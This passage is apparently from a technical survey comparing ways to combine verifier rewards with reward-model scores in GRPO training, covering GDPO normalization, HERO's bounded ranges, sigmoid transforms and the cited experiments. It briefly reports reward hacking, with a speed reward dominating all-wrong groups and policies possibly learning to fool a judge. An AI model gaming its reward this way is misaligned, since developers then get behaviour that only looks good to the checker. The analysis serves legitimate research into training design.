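Here s is the spread of the original scores in the group. The factor and the offset can differ from prompt to prompt. A small constant in the denominator would make the cancellation slightly inexact, but this matters only when s is also very small.

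GDPO also handles rewards that nearly cancel. In the earlier example, where the correct responses scored 0.0 and 0.1 and the wrong ones 2.0 and 2.1, standardizing each reward first gives advantages of 0.48, 0.53, −0.53 and −0.48, so correctness again determines which responses are reinforced.

### What the coefficients mean afterwards

After this normalization, the coefficients are the effective weights. With coefficients of 1 for the verifier and 0.5 for the reward model, the verifier has 67% of the weight in every group that contains both correct and wrong responses, regardless of the pass rate or the scale of the scores.

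But a developer who switches from a plain sum can't keep the old w_m, because it now multiplies standard deviations instead of points. In the example, the original scores have a spread of 0.768, so with w_m = 0.5 the ratio of the score's contribution to the verifier's was 0.77 in the plain sum, but it is 0.5 in GDPO. With w_m = 1, GDPO would give C an advantage of 0.17, and training would reinforce a wrong answer whichever reward model is used. Normalization makes the balance between the two rewards independent of the scores' scale, but the developer still has to choose a good balance.

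Longer reward model training widens the gaps between scores unevenly, and normalizing within a group does not undo that either. It does limit outliers. In a group of G responses, no standardized score can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four responses, 2.65 for eight and 3.87 for 16. If the reward model gave C a score of 1,000, that score would still add at most 0.5 × 1.73 = 0.87 to C's advantage, less than the 1 that C loses for being wrong.

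If w_m is below w_v × √(2 / G), every correct response in a group of G ranks above every wrong one. This is because two standardized reward model scores in the group can differ by at most √(2G), while the verifier's standardized rewards for correct and wrong responses differ by at least 2. With w_v = 1, the limit on w_m is 0.71 for four responses, 0.50 for eight and 0.35 for 16. The limit guarantees only the ranking, so a wrong response can still have a positive advantage.

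### The argument from lost distinctions

Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO differently. They consider groups of two responses, where each response gets two rewards that are either 0 or 1, and compare a group whose totals are 0 and 1 to one whose totals are 0 and 2.

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
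| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |

Suppose a group has two responses, and the first satisfies neither of two requirements. GRPO produces the same update whether the second satisfies one requirement or both. The GDPO paper argues that satisfying both deserves a stronger update, which GDPO provides. The second response's normalized rewards add up to 0.71 if it satisfies one requirement and 1.41 if it satisfies both. (The paper computes the standard deviation by dividing by the number of responses minus one. Dividing by the number of responses would give 1 and 2.) GRPO without division by the standard deviation also separates the two cases, but the paper shows that GDPO produces many more distinct advantages as the number of responses or rewards grows.

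One of their examples is mistaken. They take three responses with rewards of 1, 1, 0 from one source and 0, 0, 1 from the other, so all three totals are 1, and state that GDPO yields nonzero advantages. But the second reward is one minus the first, so the two cancel exactly after standardizing, and GDPO's advantages are zero too.

This argument is weak for reward model scores, because they almost never tie. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple on image captions, tries to extend it to continuous rewards. It proves that under GRPO, with the other responses held fixed, a response's advantage depends only on its total reward, so different combinations with the same total get the same advantage. But any method that turns several rewards into one advantage must treat some combinations alike, and GDPO does so too, though for different combinations. For a mixture with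 a reward model, the better argument for GDPO is that the group's spreads and the developer's coefficients determine how many points of score offset a difference in correctness, instead of the accidental scale of the scores.

### A correct answer's value depends on the group

That rate now varies from group to group. The table shows the standardized verifier rewards in a group of eight.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Correct response | Wrong response | Difference |
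|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 3.02 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 3.02 |
| 8 | 0 | – | – |

With equal coefficients, the last column also gives the score lead, in standard deviations, that a wrong response needs to overtake a correct one. Multiplying this lead by the standard deviation of the group's scores converts it to points. If half the responses are correct, the lead is 2 standard deviations, which is 4 points on a prompt where the scores have a standard deviation of 2, and 0.2 points on a prompt where it is 0.1. Under a plain sum with equal coefficients, the lead would be 1 point on both prompts.

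A varying rate is reasonable if the reward model scores different kinds of prompts on different scales, so that 0.1 points on one prompt represents as large a difference in quality as 2 points on another. It is harmful if a group's scores are close together because the responses are equally good. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

On hard prompts, the verifier penalizes each wrong response only slightly. When one response in eight is correct, each wrong one loses 0.38. With w_m = 0.5, a wrong response then gets a positive advantage if its score is more than 0.76 standard deviations above the group's mean. If the scores are roughly normal, about one wrong response in five is that far above the mean. The plain sum is no safer, because with the same coefficients and a spread of 1 it would reinforce wrong responses whose scores are more than 0.25 standard deviations above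 the mean. The correct response still gets a much larger advantage in most such groups, but a policy that often sees such prompts will also learn from wrong responses that the reward model scores highly.

### What happens in uniform groups

As with GRPO, the reward model alone decides the update in a uniform group, however little its scores differ. Scores of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, exactly as scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 would. (The formula for standardizing each reward in *GDPO* has no constant in the denominator, so code that followed it literally would divide zero by zero for the verifier.)

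GDPO handles these groups better in one respect. Its advantages there are w_m × z_m, so a small w_m keeps them small relative to those in other groups, whereas GRPO's division cancels w_m.

The batch step partly undoes this. Suppose a fraction u of the groups is uniform and the two rewards are uncorrelated in the rest. The variance of the advantages over the batch is then

(1 − u) × w_v² + w_m²

As more groups become uniform, the verifier's term shrinks and the division enlarges what remains. The table shows the effect for w_v = 1 and w_m = 0.1. A developer might choose this w_m so that the reward model only breaks ties.

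| Uniform groups | Spread of advantages in a uniform group after the batch step | Score's share of the batch's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 2% |
| 90% | 0.30 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.71 | 50% |

If a policy already solves nearly all its training problems, the reward model's scores would thus determine half of its update, even though the coefficients are still ten to one.

Whether this is harmful depends on why the group is uniform. If all the responses are correct, the reward model's scores favor some correct answers over others, for instance those with the clearest explanations. If all are marked wrong, the scores may favor a correct answer that the checker rejected, or whichever wrong answer looks most convincing.

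In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) encountered the second kind of group. They trained diffusion language models, which can fill in several tokens at once, with one reward for correctness and another for the number of tokens decoded per pass through the network. They standardized each reward separately, as in GDPO. They warn that when every response in a group is wrong, the speed reward alone determines the training signal, which often leads to reward hacking. To prevent this, they kept a prompt only if at least one response was correct and the decoding speeds differed by at least a set amount, and they sampled new prompts until the batch was full. Without this filter, training on grade-school mathematics improved more slowly, leveled off lower and eventually collapsed. Because the comparison removes both conditions at once, it does not show how much of the collapse came from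 the all-wrong groups.

Such filtering wastes the responses that the policy has already written for the discarded prompts. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a common filter that discards all uniform groups. On small Qwen3 models, it lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points compared with ordinary GRPO given the same number of generated tokens. They also tested a filter that uses less compute. It predicts the policy's success rate on each prompt before the policy writes any responses, and selects prompts with a prediction near one half. At the standard learning rate, this filter raised the share of groups with both correct and wrong responses by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy improved in only some settings, and not in those where the share rose most. Giving more groups a nonzero update is therefore a weak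 reason to add a reward model.

A developer can stop the reward model from affecting groups in which the checker rejected every response by setting z_m to zero there, with no extra computation. But the reward model then can't reward correct answers that the checker rejected, so this option suits a reliable checker better than a strict one.

Small score differences need a separate remedy, such as a larger constant in the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the scores from 5.00 to 5.03 would keep only 10% of their standardized size, while the scores in the four-response example would keep 88%. But the constant is in the reward model's score units, so the developer has to choose it again for a new reward model. Another option is to subtract the group mean and divide by a frozen spread measured before training. This keeps small differences small in every group, but the spread also has to be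 measured again for a new reward model.

### The tool-calling experiment

The main evidence for GDPO with fixed rewards comes from training language models to call external tools, such as a weather service or a database. Liu and colleagues used 4,000 training examples, each with a question and the correct calls. The format reward was 1 if the response had all the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched the correct ones.

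The experiments used Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Each model was trained for 100 steps with four responses per prompt, then tested on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark. The results are averages over five runs.

| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
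| 1.5B, GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO improved accuracy by 2.6 points on the smaller model and 1.7 on the larger one. It improved format by 4.3 points on the smaller model but only 0.6 on the larger. The number of steps needed to learn the format varied more between runs with GDPO than with GRPO.

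The 0% came from training without division, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about the same correctness reward as with GDPO but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the ranges of the two rewards suggest another explanation. Within a group, the correctness reward can have a spread of up to 3 and the format reward only 0.5, so correctness can easily outweigh format in the sum. Dividing by the group's spread does not change this balance within a group. But when all four responses have the same correctness reward, division enlarges the format difference to the same spread as in any other group, and the policy can learn the format from it. Such amplification is dangerous with an unreliable reward model, but if this explanation is right, it was useful here because the format check was reliable.

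The experiment also doesn't show whether GDPO's results come from its finer distinctions or from a simple change of weights. If the correctness reward had a typical spread of 1.5 and the format reward 0.5, format would have an effective weight of 25% in the plain sum and 50% under GDPO. A sum with a larger coefficient for format might have done as well, but the tool-calling comparison didn't include one.

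Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on programming problems, rewarding programs for passing tests, for being correct within a length limit and for running without errors. GDPO's pass rates were within 0.7 points of GRPO's on all four test sets, and the share of its programs with errors was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower. GDPO also did mostly better in their experiments on mathematics with a length limit.

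The rewards in all these experiments came from fixed rules with known ranges, so the experiments support using GDPO on a reward model's scores only indirectly. GDPO enlarges differences in both kinds of reward. A format rule is equally reliable on every prompt, but small differences between a reward model's scores may be noise.

### Tests with less dependable rewards

Ye and colleagues' captioning experiments come closer, because language models judged the captions. The first reward was the share of a caption's claims that were true and referred to something a person could point to in the image. The second was the share of a reference caption's content that the caption covered, and the third was a rating of clarity, fluency and coherence. All three lay between 0 and 1 and had equal coefficients in this comparison. The model was Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters.

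| Version | Correctness and completeness (DCScore) | Usefulness for answering questions (CaptionQA) | Pairwise comparisons (CapArena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Standardize, then add | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |
| Add, then standardize | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |

Adding the rewards before normalizing them made the model worse on all three benchmarks than it had been before training. The paper gives one result per version, so it is hard to know how much a second run would differ. What appears to be the same trained model scores −12.0 on CapArena in one comparison and −19.0 in another, which suggests that differences of several points on that benchmark are noise. The drop of 60 points is much larger.

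The version that added first also produced short captions, averaging 96 in length compared with 203 for the version that standardized first. A run without a length limit had a similar outcome, with captions averaging 81 and a DCScore of 39.0. The model may therefore have failed by learning to write short, safe captions, which different coefficients might have prevented. Still, the result shows that a plain sum can fail even when the rewards have equal ranges and equal coefficients.

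Joarder and colleagues faced the same mismatch of scales as a developer using a reward model when they trained language models on mathematics without an answer key. They used two rewards. The agreement reward was the fraction of a prompt's responses that reached the same final answer, which lies between 0 and 1. The other reward, self-certainty, measures how far the policy's next-token predictions are from a uniform distribution, averaged over the response. Its values depend on the vocabulary size and have no natural relation to those of the agreement reward.

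Accuracy fell when the rewards were added before normalizing. Self-certainty dominated the gradient, and the agreement reward had almost no effect. Each reward was therefore standardized within groups of seven responses and given a coefficient of 0.5.

Normalization alone balanced the rewards, but the policy still degenerated around step 240. Training on self-certainty alone had produced templates of about 100 tokens regardless of the problem, and training on agreement alone had produced ever longer responses. Training remained stable over 340 steps only after a penalty was added on the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the loss of variety in the policy's output. With the penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept about 89% of its peak accuracy on grade-school mathematics, while the accuracy of models trained on either reward alone fell to zero. Neither reward came from a verifier or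 a model of human preferences, so the experiment is better evidence about the mismatch of scales than about how a reward model would behave.

### Fixed constants instead of group statistics

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, combined the rewards without measuring any spread. They trained policies to answer questions with a search engine. A verifier compared the final answer with the known one, giving an outcome reward r_o of 1 or 0. A separate language model scored each intermediate step against written principles such as relevance and consistency, giving a process reward r_p between 0 and 1. Their method, ReNorm, starts by subtracting each reward's mean. It then assumes that both means are about one half, which gives

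reward for a step = r_p + r_o − 1

A step's reward lies between −1 and 0 if the final answer is wrong, and between 0 and 1 if it is correct. No step in a failed attempt can therefore earn a positive reward, whatever the assumed means, but it can still have a positive advantage. The training used PPO, so this happens if, for example, the value function predicts −0.5 and the step receives −0.1.

The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over three question sets, for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy.

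| How the rewards were combined | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReNorm | 0.491 |
| All process rewards added to the outcome reward | 0.446 |
| Process rewards rescaled to add up to between 0 and 1 | 0.436 |
| Raw process reward at each step | 0.384 |

One of ReNorm's three figures is higher here than in the paper's main results, but using the lower figure reduces its average to 0.486 and does not change the order. ReNorm did much better than the raw process reward, even though both used the same judge and neither divided by a measure of spread. Tying the reward for a step to the correctness of the final answer therefore seems to have mattered more than equalizing the scales.

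Xu and colleagues also replaced their judge with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on preference comparisons. This is the most direct test here of a preference-trained score, and accuracy was lower than with Search-R1, which uses only the outcome reward. Averaged over seven question sets, accuracy was 0.292 versus 0.327 for the 3-billion-parameter policy and 0.326 versus 0.376 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

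Inaccurate scores are a likely reason. On a set of about 2,000 steps labeled correct or incorrect, the reward model classified 55.9% correctly and the paper's own judge 61.3%. The reward model was trained to rate whole answers rather than single search steps. Scale may also have contributed, because ReNorm's guarantee holds only if the process reward stays between 0 and 1. A raw score of 3 on a step in a failed attempt would give a reward of 2. A developer using ReNorm with a reward model would first have to bound the model's scores to that range.

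### How much weight a normalized reward can carry

Per-reward normalization lets a developer compare coefficients directly, and Singh and colleagues provide the most careful test of what different values do. Their second reward estimated how much each part of a solution improved the chance of a correct answer. They cut each response at five points and had the policy write several continuations from each cut. The fraction that ended correctly was the estimated value at that point, and each segment received the change in value from its start to its end. They centered this reward within each response, normalized it, and added it to GRPO's advantage for the verifier's reward:

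advantage for a token = GRPO advantage + α × normalized step reward

Training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems for 32 steps with the verifier's reward alone raised accuracy by 5.6 points. Over 14 paired runs, adding the step reward with α = 0.25, 0.5 or 1 gave results equivalent to the verifier alone within 3 points. Over eight paired runs with α = 5, accuracy was 12.4 points lower than with the verifier alone.

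At α = 5, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% even though the second reward was accurate. Throughout training, the part of its update that distinguished between steps pointed in almost the same direction as an independent estimate of what would improve accuracy. But the policy's output became much more random, and its KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times as large as at the lower weights. A second reward can therefore ruin training just because its weight is too high, even if it measures the right thing. The result at the low weights is less informative than it looks, because a margin of 3 points is more than half of the gain from the verifier's reward.

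In further experiments with a lower learning rate, the continuations for the step reward took up 91% of all generated tokens, and with the same number of tokens the verifier alone ended 14.3 points ahead. Reward models need only one pass through the network to score a response, so this comparison does not apply to them. A closer analogue is a small model that predicted the chance of success from the policy's internal state, because it needed no continuations. Depending on how its predictions were used, accuracy with the same number of tokens was 0.4 points lower or 0.7 points higher than with the verifier alone. With the same training time, it was lower in both cases, by 1.2 and 0.7 points.

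All these step rewards estimated the chance of a correct final answer, which the verifier could already check reliably on these problems. A reward model has more to add when it detects something the verifier misses, such as clarity or a correct answer that a strict checker rejects. If it mostly predicts correctness, these results suggest starting with w_m well below w_v and comparing the run with one that uses only the verifier.

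## Bounding the score so that it cannot overrule the verifier

The verifier gives a correct answer 1 point more than a wrong one. If a developer compresses the reward model's scores so that any two differ by less than 1, every correct response gets a higher total than every wrong one, however large the raw scores become. The reward model then affects the ranking only among responses with the same verdict.

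### A sigmoid around the raw score

An early formula of this kind comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, which describes mathematics models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

r = σ(0.5 × m) + (v − 1)

As in ReNorm, correct responses receive rewards between 0 and 1 and wrong ones between −1 and 0, but here σ bounds the score. The table shows the formula's results for the earlier example of four responses to a mathematics problem.

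| Response | m | Reward | Reward with 4m | Reward with m + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.994 |
| B (correct) | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.996 |
| C (wrong) | 1.4 | −0.33 | −0.06 | −0.003 |
| D (wrong) | −0.6 | −0.57 | −0.77 | −0.009 |

In the plain sum, C overtook A when the scores quadrupled. Bounding the score prevents this, but the margin between a correct and a wrong answer can still be very small. A correct answer with a score of −6 receives 0.05, and a wrong one with a score of 6 receives −0.05.

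Like any nonlinear transform of raw scores, the formula also makes the result depend on the offset again. Scores of −2 and 2 become 0.27 and 0.73. If the reward model's offset for that prompt were 10 points higher, they would become 0.982 and 0.998, and the difference would shrink from 0.46 to 0.016. In a group where half the responses are correct and the two scores are equally common among both correct and wrong responses, the verifier's effective weight would rise from 68% to 98%. The reward model would therefore influence training much more on some prompts than on others.

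The coefficient of 0.5 also suits only one scale. If scores are four times as large, −2 and 2 become −8 and 8, and σ maps them to 0.018 and 0.982. The rewards are then nearly binary and differ little among good responses or among bad ones.

Yang and colleagues trained with GRPO, sampling 32 responses per problem and dividing by the group's standard deviation. They kept only problems on which two to five of eight earlier responses had been correct. If the policy solves a problem 25% of the time, all 32 responses fail in only about one group in 10,000, so groups with all responses correct or all wrong were probably rare at first. Once the policy solves it 95% of the time, 19% of groups are entirely correct, and in those groups the division enlarges any score differences that remain after σ is applied. The published benchmark results are for the finished models, so they don't isolate the formula's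 contribution.

### Separate ranges for correct and wrong responses

Tao and colleagues proposed a bound that depends on neither the offset nor the scale. Their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), which Meta published in October 2025, splits each group by the verifier's verdict. It then rescales the scores using the lowest and highest score among responses with the same verdict:

wrong responses: −α + 2α × (m − min) / (max − min + ε)

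correct responses: 1 − β + 2β × (m − min) / (max − min + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero. Wrong responses receive rewards between −α and α, and correct ones between 1 − β and 1 + β. If α + β is below 1, every correct response receives a higher reward than every wrong one. The paper allows each to be as high as 1, so the developer has to check the sum. Both were set to 0.05 when the training problems were easy to verify and to 0.1 otherwise.

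With α = β = 0.05, responses A to D receive rewards of 0.95, 1.05, 0.05 and −0.05. Multiplying the scores by 4 or adding 10 to them leaves these rewards the same, apart from a negligible effect of ε. If only one response has a given verdict, it receives the lowest reward in that verdict's range, because its score is both the minimum and the maximum.

As with the limit on w_m in GDPO, the guarantee covers only the ranking. Suppose one of 16 responses is correct and receives 0.95, one wrong response receives 0.05, and the other 14 receive almost −0.05. The group's mean is about 0.02, so the best wrong response has a small positive advantage. With equal ranges and G responses, if α is at most 1 / (2(G − 1)), no wrong response has a positive advantage in a group with at least one correct response. This limit is 0.071 for eight responses and 0.033 for 16.

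### How HERO performed

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base as the policy and AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model. Tao and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on its own correct solutions, then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 problems, sampling eight responses to each. Depending on the run, the problems were all easy to verify, all hard to verify, or an even mix.

A program graded the answers on four easy-to-verify test sets. GPT-4o compared answers with reference solutions on two hard-to-verify sets. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

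| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to verify | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to verify | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
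| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| Mixed | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every comparison, including those with a weaker policy, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, where it led the better of the two single rewards by 2.0 to 5.6 points. This consistency is more convincing than any single figure, because the paper gives only one result for each setup. HardVerify-Math, one of the hard-to-verify tests, has only 250 problems with one answer to each, so its results have a standard error of about 3 points.

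Bounding seems to account for most of HERO's gain over the verifier alone. HERO also gives some prompts more weight than others. After training on easy-to-verify problems, accuracy on the easy-to-verify tests was 58.3% with the verifier alone, 60.8% for HERO without the prompt weighting, and 62.0% for full HERO. On HardVerify-Math, the corresponding figures were 61.0%, 69.4%, and 73.2%.

Ranking the wrong responses mattered most. With graded rewards for wrong responses and a fixed reward for correct ones, accuracy was 61.4% on easy-to-verify tests and 68.4% on hard-to-verify ones, compared with 59.4% and 62.2% without those graded rewards. The reward model may have given higher scores to correct answers that the checker rejected, or to wrong answers that made partial progress. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

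### Whether a plain sum would have done as well

Tao and colleagues compared HERO with sums that used fixed coefficients. They report the verifier's coefficient, and the reward model's was presumably the remainder. They do not say whether they normalized the scores before adding them, and normalization makes a large difference. The last two columns below are calculated for a group with half its responses correct. One assumes raw scores with a spread of 2, and the other assumes scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 with a spread of 0.3.

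| Verifier's coefficient | Easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math | Verifier's effective weight, raw scores | Verifier's effective weight, rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 | 3% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 | 20% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 | 69% | 94% |

The best sum was only 0.4 points better than the verifier alone on both tests. If the scores were raw, two of the three sums gave the verifier very little influence, and the experiment shows only that badly balanced sums do badly. If the scores were rescaled to between 0 and 1, the result would be stronger evidence for HERO, because the sum with a coefficient of 0.9 would also have ranked every correct response above every wrong one. It would have given the verifier about as much weight as HERO does in such a group, roughly 93%.

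The 55.9% is odd under either assumption. This sum was the closest to using the verifier alone, yet it scored 2.4 points lower than the verifier alone and lower than both other sums. Variation between training runs could explain this. If so, other small differences in these experiments are also unreliable. A fair test of HERO would compare it with a sum whose coefficient the developer had tuned after measuring the spread of the scores.

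### Small differences in uniform groups

Rescaling by the minimum and maximum stretches even a small spread of scores to the full range, provided ε is much smaller than the spread. Suppose four responses are all wrong and score 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03. With α = 0.05, HERO gives them approximately −0.05, −0.017, 0.017 and 0.05, about the same as it would for scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8.

Whether this is dangerous depends on what GRPO does next.

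| Group of four | Largest advantage without division by the group's spread | Largest advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, two wrong | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| All wrong, scores from 5.00 to 5.03 | 0.05 | 1.34 |

The small range keeps the reward model's influence small only without the division. The division cancels α, as it cancels w_m in a plain sum, and a negligible difference between wrong answers then affects the policy more than the verifier's verdict does in the mixed group.

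Tao and colleagues do not say whether they divided by the group's spread. They used the verl library. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of noisy verifiers, also used verl and describes the standard GRPO it ran there as standardizing advantages within each group. A developer who wants HERO's bound to hold in uniform groups should check the advantage calculation and turn off division by the spread.

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to filter out small differences. They trained agents to fix software bugs, with test suites as the verifier. The policy also judged its own attempts. Given a reference solution, it compared pairs that had both passed or both failed, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to its choices gave each attempt a score.

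They standardized the scores within each verdict, and set those within half a standard deviation of the mean to zero. They then compressed, centered and rescaled the rest to between −a and a. The reward was

r = v + a × q, with q between −1 and 1

where a could differ between passing and failing attempts, as long as the two values added up to less than 1. In the main runs, a was 0.15 for failures and 0 for passes.

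The filter removes scores near the middle of a group, but because it acts after standardization, it does not account for how close together the raw scores are. Four scores from 5.00 to 5.03 would still give −0.15, 0, 0 and 0.15. A threshold on the raw differences would set all four to zero, but it would again depend on the scale.

The paper describes both GRPO's advantage, which divides by the group's spread, and the leave-one-out advantage, which subtracts the mean reward of the other responses and does not divide. With the leave-one-out advantage, the four rewards become −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2, while a single passing attempt among three failures would get about 1. Without the division, the bound on the reward also limits the update.

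On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, the method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.0% to 33.2% after 270 training steps. Random rewards in the same range gave 30.9% accuracy and lowered the share of issues solved in at least one of three tries from 45.0% to 42.8%. Random scores therefore barely lowered average accuracy when they could not overrule the tests. These figures come from repeated evaluations of trained models, and results from another training run might differ by more.

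### HERO's prompt weight still depends on scale

HERO multiplies the rewards for each prompt by a weight that grows with the spread of its raw scores:

weight = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × σ(k × (s − average s))

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores in the group, and the average is a running mean over prompts. Tao and colleagues reason that the policy can learn more from a prompt whose scores are widely spread. The paper's main text gives w_min = 0.5, w_max = 2.0 and k = 5, while its appendix gives 0.4, 3.0 and 6.

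Because s is in raw points, rescaling the reward model's scores changes the weights. The table uses the settings from the main text.

| Average spread | Weight when s is 20% below average | Weight when s is 20% above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.97 |

The weighting has almost no effect when the scale is small, and effectively switches between its minimum and maximum when the scale is large. Replacing the difference with s / average s − 1 would remove the dependence on scale, although the reward model's errors could still cause a wide spread.

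The weight also cancels if GRPO divides by the group's spread, because every reward in the group is multiplied by the same weight. The paper calls this step advantage reweighting, but its formula multiplies the reward. A developer who keeps the division has to multiply the advantages by the weight afterwards. If the experiments used the formula as written with the division, the apparent gains from weighting, 1.2 points on easy-to-verify tests and 3.8 on HardVerify-Math, must have been noise.

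### Log-sigmoid transforms

A developer can limit the benefit of very high scores without forcing all scores into a narrow range. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose the transform

u = log σ(m − m_ref)

where m_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. They derive it from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which reweights each response by exp(u / β). If the developer wants this weight to grow with the probability that the response is good, u should be the logarithm of that probability. A good response here is one that people would prefer to the reference, so the probability is σ(m − m_ref), the quantity that Preference as Reward uses directly.

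Suppose people prefer response A to the reference response 99% of the time, and response B 99.9% of the time. The raw scores of A and B differ by 2.3, so with β = 1 the optimal policy raises the odds of B relative to A by a factor of 10. The transform reduces this factor to 1.01. The smaller factor seems right because a reward model probably can't distinguish two such responses reliably.

If the judgments are independent, the sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good in every respect. For example, people might prefer one response to the reference 90% of the time for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness, and another 45% and 99% of the time. The two responses have the same total raw score, but the first has a higher transformed total because it is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects. *CSPF* (2026) uses this transform as a baseline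 for combining several reward models.

Wang and colleagues tested log σ of the centered score with PPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed scores gave higher win rates than the raw ones at every distance from the starting policy. For helpfulness, they centered the scores on an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt. Centering alone made no difference, and applying log σ without centering did worse than the raw scores. The Qwen2.5-Math formula may have the same problem because it also applies a sigmoid without centering, although σ and log σ behave differently at low scores.

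The transform alone does not stop the score from overruling the verifier, because it has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. Far below the reference, it falls by about one point for each point the score drops. With R = v + u, a correct response 3 points below the reference receives −2.05, which is less than the −0.13 for a wrong response 2 points above it. The result also still depends on the scale of the scores. The transform suits a mixture of several reward models better than one in which a reliable verifier should take priority.

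### Reward models with fixed units

Another option is to train a reward model whose output already has units. Wang and colleagues point out that if each training response has its own label, good or bad, the usual loss makes σ(m) the probability that the response is good:

loss = −log σ(m) for a good response, and −log(1 − σ(m)) for a bad one

Adding a constant to every score now changes the loss, so the labels determine the zero point. If 82 of 100 labels for similar responses are good, a score of 1.5 gives the lowest average loss, and adding 10 to that score raises the loss from 0.47 to 2.07.

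Longer training can still make the model overconfident, but its probabilities always stay between 0 and 1. In the sum w_v × v + w_m × σ(m), a wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one as long as w_m is no larger than w_v. This guarantee doesn't require any statistics from the group.

For mathematics, the labels often exist already. Yang and colleagues labeled six responses to each of 618,000 problems by checking the final answers, but then trained their reward model on comparisons between correct and incorrect responses. This discarded the information that would have fixed the zero point of the model's scores. A loss computed on each response separately would have kept that information, though the model might then have ranked responses to the same problem less well.

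A probabilistic reward model's scores have fixed units only if the probability refers to a defined event, such as passing a test. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats the quality of each response as a random variable, and its framework includes ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, which have no fixed scale, as a special case.

Yes/no judgments from a language model also have a fixed scale. Tao and colleagues replaced the rule-based checker with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used no reward model. After training on mixed problems, accuracy on the hard-to-verify tests was 63.3%, compared with 58.9% for the rule-based checker and 64.1% for HERO. After training on easy-to-verify problems, the figures were 62.5%, 57.1% and 66.3%. A better verifier can therefore provide much of the benefit of a mixture without the scale problem. But a group of responses that all receive the same judgment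 still gives no training signal, and the policy may learn to fool the judge.

### When the verifier is wrong

The main objection to all strict bounds is that they preserve the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier rejects a correct answer, even the highest score cannot rank it above an accepted one. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that an unreliable verifier biases how HERO divides each group.

Their test of checkers on 750 responses to hard-to-grade problems gives an idea of how often this happens. The acceptance rates imply that about 51% of the responses were correct, and from that we can calculate how many of the rejected responses were correct. The last column assumes that the checker and AceMath-7B-RM make independent errors.

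| Checker | Rejected responses that were correct | Rejected responses scoring 7 or more that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| math_verify, verl version | 25% | 54% |
| math_verify, library version | 40% | 70% |
| math_reward | 49% | 77% |

At least 96% of the responses that each of these checkers accepted were correct, so ranking accepted responses above rejected ones is right on average, even when the rejected ones score highly. The harm comes from the size of the reward gap between them. When α = 0.1, HERO gives at most 0.1 to a rejected response with a 54% chance of being correct, and in a group with several accepted responses, training makes the model less likely to produce it.

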